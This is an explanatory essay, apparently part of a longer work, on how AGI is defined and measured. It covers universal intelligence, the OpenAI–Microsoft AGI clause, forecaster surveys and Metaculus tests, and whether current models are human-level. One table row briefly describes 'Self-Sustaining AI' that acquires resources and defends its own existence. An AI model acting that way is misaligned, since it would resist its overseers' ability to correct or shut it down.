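Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It need not have all these skills at once. If a hospital needed a radiologist, the system could learn radiology and soon do it better than people. They propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks.

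The idea is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike him, they refuse to call the result general and oppose benchmarks tied to human scores. They see no reason to aim for human level, because a system that improves by playing against itself can surpass that level without imitating people.

The definition still refers to people, though, and someone has to choose which humans "exceed humans" means. It also leaves open how quickly the system must learn. Tasks outside human ability count only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined.

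They also argue that specialists will beat generalists, so different AI systems should predict protein structures and fold laundry. Training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, and AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein structures by targeting that problem alone. But they allow that one system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. A customer would see a single system that could do both jobs, and it would count as general under a definition based on results.

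### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a measure that leaves people out. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this definition into a formula.

On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

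The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine.
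- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Σ** (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards for every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better in most of the environments with large weights.

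Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But a system doesn't have to be strong in all of them to score highly, since very complex environments have tiny weights. If the measure gives less weight to distant rewards, a program can get as close to the maximum score as its makers like, even by storing the ideal agent's early moves in a table, much as Block's machine stores its replies.

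### Changing the reference machine

A small example shows how much depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, Steady and Alternating. The agent earns rewards in Steady by pressing the same key every turn, and in Alternating by switching keys every turn. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in Steady and nothing in Alternating, while agent B gets the reverse.

On one reference machine, the shortest program for Steady is 1 bit long and the shortest for Alternating is 3 bits. (Real programs would be longer.) Agent A scores 2⁻¹ × 1 = 0.5, and agent B scores 2⁻³ × 1 = 0.125. Another machine might have a built-in command for alternating but need a longer program to repeat something. If that swaps the two lengths, it also swaps the scores:

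| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of Steady | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Complexity of Alternating | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Score of agent A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Score of agent B | 0.125 | 0.5 |

B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on an ordinary reference machine, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. On a machine with a one-bit command for chess, it would score at least 0.5 if it won the full reward.

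The effect of changing reference machines is limited because any machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, which adds at most its own length to an environment's complexity. But each added bit halves the environment's weight, so a ten-bit translation program could reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

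Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and concluded that scores of this kind are "entirely subjective". One of their proofs uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left key, and an environment gives no reward ever again to an agent that starts with the left key and full reward forever to one that starts with any other. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that presses the right key and then does nothing scores at least 0.99.

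Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. They agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. One could require the reference machine to have a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then one would have to choose the standard machine.

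Like Chollet's measure, universal intelligence depends on finding shortest programs, so nobody can calculate K in general. A tester who has found a 500-bit program for an environment can't always rule out a shorter one, because some shorter programs may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter don't think this ruins the definition, since a test could approximate it by trying the agent in many randomly generated environments. They point out that the mathematical definition of a random sequence is also impossible to check completely. If that definition were just a list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence against the difficulty of calculating K, but it doesn't solve the problem of the reference machine, because the tester needs a reference machine to generate the environments.

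Removing people from the definition therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion about defining AGI as a universal problem solver. If the class of problems is unrestricted, it includes some that no program can solve, and if someone restricts it, what counts as AGI depends on the restriction they choose. A reference machine is also harder to debate than a human reference population. An employer can explain why a comparison with trained translators is useful, but few people could say why one theoretical computer is a better standard than another.

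Universal intelligence also has no natural pass mark. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, but thought the score might not be very high compared with some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Anyone who wanted to use their measure to decide when AI had reached human level would have to test people first.

### Is any single threshold useful?

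Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give up the threshold itself. Their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion made the Manhattan Project's success obvious, and the bomb had immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither an obvious point of success nor immediate effects. When OpenAI released o3, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a small improvement.

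Narayanan and Kapoor think every kind of definition fails. OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to apply, and AI could transform society before it meets them. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that are good at benchmarks. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, so announcing its arrival would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

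A line can be useful even if nothing sudden happens there. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at the legal alcohol limit, but police need to know when to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more serious if the line has no reliable connection to the harm or benefit people care about.

They see little connection because they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to write new rules. But a more capable AI could shorten some of these steps. In 2025, o3 couldn't learn a job from experience, so someone had to adapt it to each kind of work. A system that learned on the job like a new employee would need less adapting and so could spread faster, although it would still need permission to prescribe drugs or run experiments.

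Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what people allow it to do (its power). They argue that people can keep supervising AI however capable it becomes. The distinction is important, but how much power is safe to give a system depends on its capability. A hospital decides how closely to supervise junior doctors by finding out what they can do, and it would need similar information about an AI system.

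Other critics object to AGI as a research goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term creates a false impression of agreement and hides political and ethical choices behind technical language. They apply this criticism to universal intelligence too. They also warn of "generality debt", their term for using a system's supposed flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, share computing resources more evenly among those goals, and give more say to other disciplines and to the people AI affects.

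They consider the reply that AGI just needs a better definition. They praise Morris and colleagues for bringing disagreements into the open, and admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids their objections. But they think AGI appeals mainly because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to add to hype however carefully researchers define them.

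These are good reasons not to organise a field around AGI, but they don't rule out comparing AI with people. Doctors record a child's height as a percentile without aiming to produce tall children. The criticism also applies to superhuman adaptable intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues propose as a new central goal without saying who decides which tasks are useful.

### Separate thresholds

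Another option is to set several thresholds, each for a specific consequence. Hendrycks and colleagues define six kinds of AI besides AGI, and say that important kinds can arrive before or after it:

| Kind of AI | What it can do | Compares AI with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | No |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids | No |
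| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence | No |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input | No |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | Yes |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | Yes |

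This is more useful than a single line for most practical decisions. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know about Pandemic AI, and knowing that the system also has a poor sense of rhythm would help it little. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, but they still want early warning of AI that improves itself, and they complain that definitions of AGI don't provide it.

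Separate thresholds still need pass marks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how sophisticated a cyberattack must be or how much more advanced the new AI systems must be. Some of these abilities, such as starting a pandemic, are also too dangerous to test directly. Testers have to use safer tasks that require some of the same skills, and comparing the results with those of trained biologists can help them interpret a score of, say, 60%.

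### Keeping people as a reference point

Human performance can be a reference point without being the goal. Engineers once rated steam engines in horsepower because buyers wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. Matching a horse was not the goal of engine design, and the unit remained useful after engines became much stronger than any horse. Similarly, hospital managers, patients and regulators can understand "as accurate as an experienced radiologist" but could not interpret a universal intelligence score. Even Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference during early development.

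METR's time horizons use human working time as their unit, and they can measure ability beyond one person's on short tasks. The scale has no maximum and no point at which a model becomes AGI. But it requires tasks that people can finish, or at least tasks for which someone can estimate the time a person would need. For a problem that no person could solve in a reasonable time, researchers need a measure specific to the problem, such as how far a predicted protein structure is from the one found by experiment.

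## What happens when a contract or a forecast depends on the definition?

A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives requires someone to decide whether a system counts as AGI, and so does a forecast of the year it will arrive. METR can report longer time horizons every few months without making that decision. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with an AGI condition for nearly seven years, and dropped the condition in April 2026 without ever announcing that a system had met it.

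### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Highly autonomous" rules out tools that need a person to direct every step. "Economically valuable work" makes jobs the measure instead of mental abilities, so a weakness such as a poor sense of rhythm matters only if it affects work with economic value. Taken literally, the phrase includes physical work such as laying bricks and washing patients, and perhaps unpaid work such as looking after one's own children.

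"Most" could refer to jobs or to pay. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $150,000 each. An AI system that outperforms only the clerks is better than people at 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 29% of the pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a definition that specifies the weighting. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) explains his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", his preferred term, has arrived when AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

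Someone also has to choose which year's jobs to count. Two centuries ago most work was farm work, and machines now outperform people at much of it. If the definition covers whatever work people are paid for when it is applied, the standard changes whenever a machine takes over a job and the people who did it find other work.

Small changes in wording can matter as much. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, which excludes physical work and makes matching human performance enough. The contract that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), its definition follows the charter's almost word for word but refers to "a highly autonomous system". The contract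 therefore seems to require a single system that can do all the work the definition covers, whereas a hundred specialised programs might together satisfy the charter's plural "systems".

The charter also includes a promise that depends on a forecast. If another project with good values and a concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter leaves the details to separate agreements and doesn't name anyone to estimate the chance. OpenAI may now care less about the term, since *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes newer principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less emphasis on AGI.

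### What AGI would have changed for Microsoft

Microsoft's early agreements gave it no rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report, *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when AGI had been reached. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's rule that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". If the board did not declare AGI, Microsoft had access through 2030, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*.

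Huxiu describes the condition as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit everyone, because it let investors profit from earlier systems without owning the one that mattered most. But it also meant that the six members of OpenAI's board could take a valuable asset from the company's largest backer by interpreting a vague sentence. Microsoft reportedly worried that they would do so too early, and Fortune notes that observers saw the board's power as leverage in negotiations.

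The vague definition also let outsiders dispute whether AGI had been reached. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite a claim in Musk's court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. If that were true, Microsoft should have had no licence to those models under the agreement.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a financial test for AGI. According to the passage quoted in Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure rests on The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder's *The true definition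 of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as supplementing, not replacing, the older wording about work.

An accountant can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but whether its systems have the *ability* to earn that much is a forecast, and the two companies could easily have disagreed about it. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a company with no competitors could make a fortune from a mediocre model and a price war could wipe out the profits from an excellent one. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that if the test only counts income and costs, reaching the figure is a matter of time. At $10 billion a year, it would take ten years even if the product never improved.

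### A panel, then a calendar

In October 2025 the companies changed the process. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new agreement also made less depend on the answer, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now continue after AGI. The next revision, announced by OpenAI (2026) six months later, went further:

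| Microsoft's rights and income | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None to OpenAI's models and products |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

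The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says the revenue payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI condition no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the condition is gone. In September, Huxiu reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement, which seems to confirm this.

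Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion can be right even if its author profits from a particular verdict, but that the author's interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. He compares it to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would have ended its payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. The panel would have solved this one problem if the companies had chosen independent experts with no share in the money.

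But neither announcement explained who would choose the experts or what evidence they would use. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and process remained the same, without restating the definition. A panel made up of Hendrycks, Chollet and Agüera y Arcas could have agreed on every test score and still disagreed about whether the system was AGI. The expert panel's role was also limited to verifying a declaration by OpenAI, so it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had never made one.

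Fletcher and Vu Khan warn that a contractual threshold can reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do, and shifting definitions. Fixed dates remove those incentives and are easy to apply. They also abandon the original purpose, because Microsoft would still have a licence to a system OpenAI built in 2029 that outperformed people at nearly all work. The two companies were able to make the change to fixed dates by mutual agreement, although the original promise was to humanity.

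Under the October terms, the experts could end Microsoft's access to research methods early, but a deadlock could not extend it beyond 2030. A fixed end date like this makes a vague definition less of a problem, because access ends even if nobody can agree on whether the definition has been met.

### One survey, two dates

Forecasters face the same problem when they ask people for a date. AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and Katja Grace and her colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

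Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare the median dates with those from the previous year's survey:

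| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply. This makes little sense, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to notice the conflict.

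Sarma and colleagues at the research organization RAND say that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. That would explain a delay, but the survey told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. More likely, people imagine different things when they read the two questions. They may think of a list of test questions when they read "every task", and of a particular surgeon or kindergarten teacher and everything that person deals with in a day when they read "every occupation".

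The wording changed the forecasts more than a year of rapid progress did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years. Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year when the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year.

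A median also doesn't show how unsure respondents are. Aguilera Briones notes that the survey with a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence also reported a 10% chance of it arriving by 2027. People arguing that it was close or far away could both cite the same survey.

### A milestone without physical work

A survey could instead ask when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That would leave out bricklaying and surgery, which should make the milestone easier to reach than the two in the AI Impacts survey.

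But the words "90th-percentile" and "every" make the forecast later. A forecaster could expect AI to be better than most lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 and still reasonably answer 2050, because a single profession where AI lagged would delay the date.

The answers would be harder to interpret if the survey's respondents had to assume that the milestone will arrive this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of that and, on that assumption, gives 2050 as the median year. The forecaster then sees only a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it will arrive by 2050, so the year with an even chance overall would be later. A headline that gives the date without the assumption overstates the forecaster's confidence.

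Even if such a survey also produced a median of 2047, its respondents would not necessarily agree with the AI Impacts respondents, because they would have answered a different question and their date would depend on an extra assumption.

### Four tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, has tried to avoid such problems by listing exact tests. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. A single system has to do all of the following:

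| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90% |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

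Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, so a company can't bundle four separate programs and call them one system.

The pass mark for mathematics turned out to be low. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section in 2023, at about the 89th percentile, according to its technical report. But the model also had to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, a rule meant to ensure that it could do mathematics and hadn't just memorised the exam. That rule made the easiest test the hardest to verify. Companies rarely publish what they train on, and SAT questions are all over the internet, so an outsider has almost no way to confirm that a model stayed under the limit.

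The conversation test is also outdated because it refers to the silver prize of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. No one can win that prize any more, so someone has to decide whether a similar experiment, such as Jones and Bergen's, is close enough.

The question specifies who decides whether a system has passed. A public demonstration counts, and so does a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. This is more detail than OpenAI and Microsoft published about their panel, though accepting the developers' word lets a company partly judge its own system.

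Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" definitions of AGI have moved from 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The strong definition includes a robotics test in which a machine must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. Because the tests are fixed, this shift is better evidence of changing expectations than a change in how people use the word "AGI" would be. It doesn't show that forecasters expect machines to do most jobs in five years, since a system could pass all four tests in the weak definition without being able to remember a meeting from the week before.

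Fixed tests also make it possible to score forecasters eventually. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose predictions deserve trust. But a question that runs for years needs a rule for replacing a test that disappears or can't be checked, preferably written before anyone knows which systems would benefit. If the judges chose a much harder replacement, the forecast date could become later even though AI had not got worse.

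Better definitions won't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. They therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to reconsider their plans in response to observable events. Their suggested triggers include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

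The software trigger would be fairly easy to test once someone had chosen the projects and a required success rate. The research trigger is ambiguous in the same way as OpenAI's "most", because half of AI research could mean half the hours, half the experiments or half the useful ideas. The AI companies also hold most of the evidence, so a government that relied on this trigger would need access to their records or a reason to trust their figures.

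## Have current systems reached human level?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the best-known argument that AGI is already here. In September, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia said much the same about GPT-6 Astra.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't say how much of either is enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that we can still recognise clear cases, such as people having general intelligence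 and pocket calculators lacking it.

Chen and colleagues present evidence in three tiers, according to Johnson. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and includes GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026. They don't insist on the third, because few people reach it.

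The argument from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation. A model might have memorised the answers to one exam, or learned tricks that work in short chats, but neither would explain good results on many kinds of task, some of them new, whereas general intelligence would. Chen and colleagues say we judge other people in the same way, without looking inside their heads.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that such an inference has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that look like fruit.

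Suppose real fruit always looks right, and so do 90% of imitations. In a shop where one item in 10,000 is an imitation, anything that looks right is almost certainly real. If half the items are imitations, the chance that it's real drops to 53%. Maudlin therefore has a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. But a tester can get that evidence by giving a model problems that an imitation couldn't solve, just as a shopper can cut the fruit open.

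Like Block, Maudlin would not accept even that, because a lookup table could pass without being intelligent. He adds that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, and cites language models as proof. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI to stage magic. We know that even a very convincing show isn't real magic, because we know the kind of methods magicians use. Feser argues that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. Even if he is right about meaning, the comparison fails for results. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but when a "simulated" mathematician proves a theorem, the proof is real and other people can use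 it.

### Parrots, oracles and chess masters

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, according to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026). The most familiar is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved unpublished mathematics problems.

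Readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) debated whether models only interpolate (fill the gaps between known examples) or can also extrapolate beyond them. One reader thought there were strong theoretical reasons to believe they only interpolate, but added that most human work, even in science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to data with many dimensions, where nearly every new input falls outside the range of known examples.

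A simple case supports the second reader's point. If a model is trained on 1,000 examples that differ in a single measurement, a new example will fall outside their range about 0.2% of the time. With 1,000 independent measurements, it will fall outside the range on at least one of them 86% of the time. The claim that a model only interpolates is therefore probably false if taken literally. A better question is how far a model can get from its training data, and answering it requires evidence from hard new problems.

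A second objection is that models make things up. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories too, and often state them with confidence. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are unreliable, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This unpredictability seems a stronger objection than the number of errors, since a user who knows which answers to check can cope with many mistakes.

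Chen and colleagues also dismiss the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true, but anyone choosing one of them to learn an unfamiliar game would pick the one who learned faster. Their argument works only if general intelligence means what a system can do now, and Chollet, among others, thinks it means how efficiently a system learns.

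Chen and colleagues' replies about goals and bodies have a different problem. They accept that models don't set their own goals, but say that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. They say an alien that communicated by radio would count too, so requiring a body shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this charge of bias puzzling, because they had themselves defined general intelligence by what humans can do.

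One could reply to Story that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, but it is harder to say that about deciding what to do next. Someone who runs a small shop for a year has to notice that umbrella sales are falling, decide that this matters and choose how to respond. An oracle that waits for questions can't do that job, however good its answers are. So either the definition covers fewer human tasks than it seems to, or having goals matters to whether a system meets it.

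### The rebuttal, and what has happened since

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that others later redefined it as good benchmark scores or economically useful work.

Their history is selective. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about machines replacing people at work, so the economic reading of AGI is not a recent dilution. They also criticise definitions based on behaviour while citing Legg and Hutter's definition as a standard. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent obtains, so it is purely behavioural.

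The stronger part of the rebuttal is about how models reach their answers. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort new ones. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. A 2025 study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote provides evidence for the professor's advantage described earlier. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when the material included a statement that the evidence was uncertain.

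Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list what models lacked in early 2026, and parts of the list are now out of date. They played down the first AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. Specialists had worked on it for generations, so obscurity can't explain why it had stayed open.

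Their claim that models fail in unfamiliar settings needs at least a large exception, because the best models now learn the ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people. Marcus wrote in September that he felt vindicated to see an OpenAI model build symbolic models of the world, an approach he had argued for for nearly a decade. While playing one game, Astra wrote down the current level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and linked these to the exact controls. The claim that models struggle with long tasks is also weaker now that the time horizons METR measures have grown.

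Other parts of the rebuttal still hold. Models mostly work on goals that people give them. The news study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it may no longer describe the best ones, but no results in mathematics or video games contradict it. The rebuttal's economic evidence was never very informative. For example, it includes a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the systems were excellent.

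In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This figure is a forecast about a method, though people still quote it as a judgment of today's models. Since the survey, models have changed in more than size. If AGI arrived through a mixture of larger models and new training techniques, both the 76% and those who disagreed with them could claim to have been right.

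### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) takes its title from the closing words of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the press briefing. Elsewhere, Brockman was more careful, saying that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

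Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had an obvious interest in the claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time.

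AGI Society examined both statements a week after the release and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Besides ARC-AGI-3, its main figures are these:

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
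| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating multi-step tasks | 41.4% |

These scores are shares of tasks or questions, not comparisons with people, so they don't show that the model is superb at mathematics and mediocre at office work. A typical office worker might score 90% or 20% on AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4% could be well below or well above human performance. Speed also affects the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the time per OSWorld task at roughly 40 minutes, compared with 75 for the previous model, and an employer would want to know how long a person takes.

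AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. A commenter on Leiter Reports had taken this worry further, asking what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since the boundary between one model and the next is partly a matter of branding.

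Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but his standard required AI to match all human cognitive abilities, and Brockman never said that Astra did.

### Ten tasks and a bet

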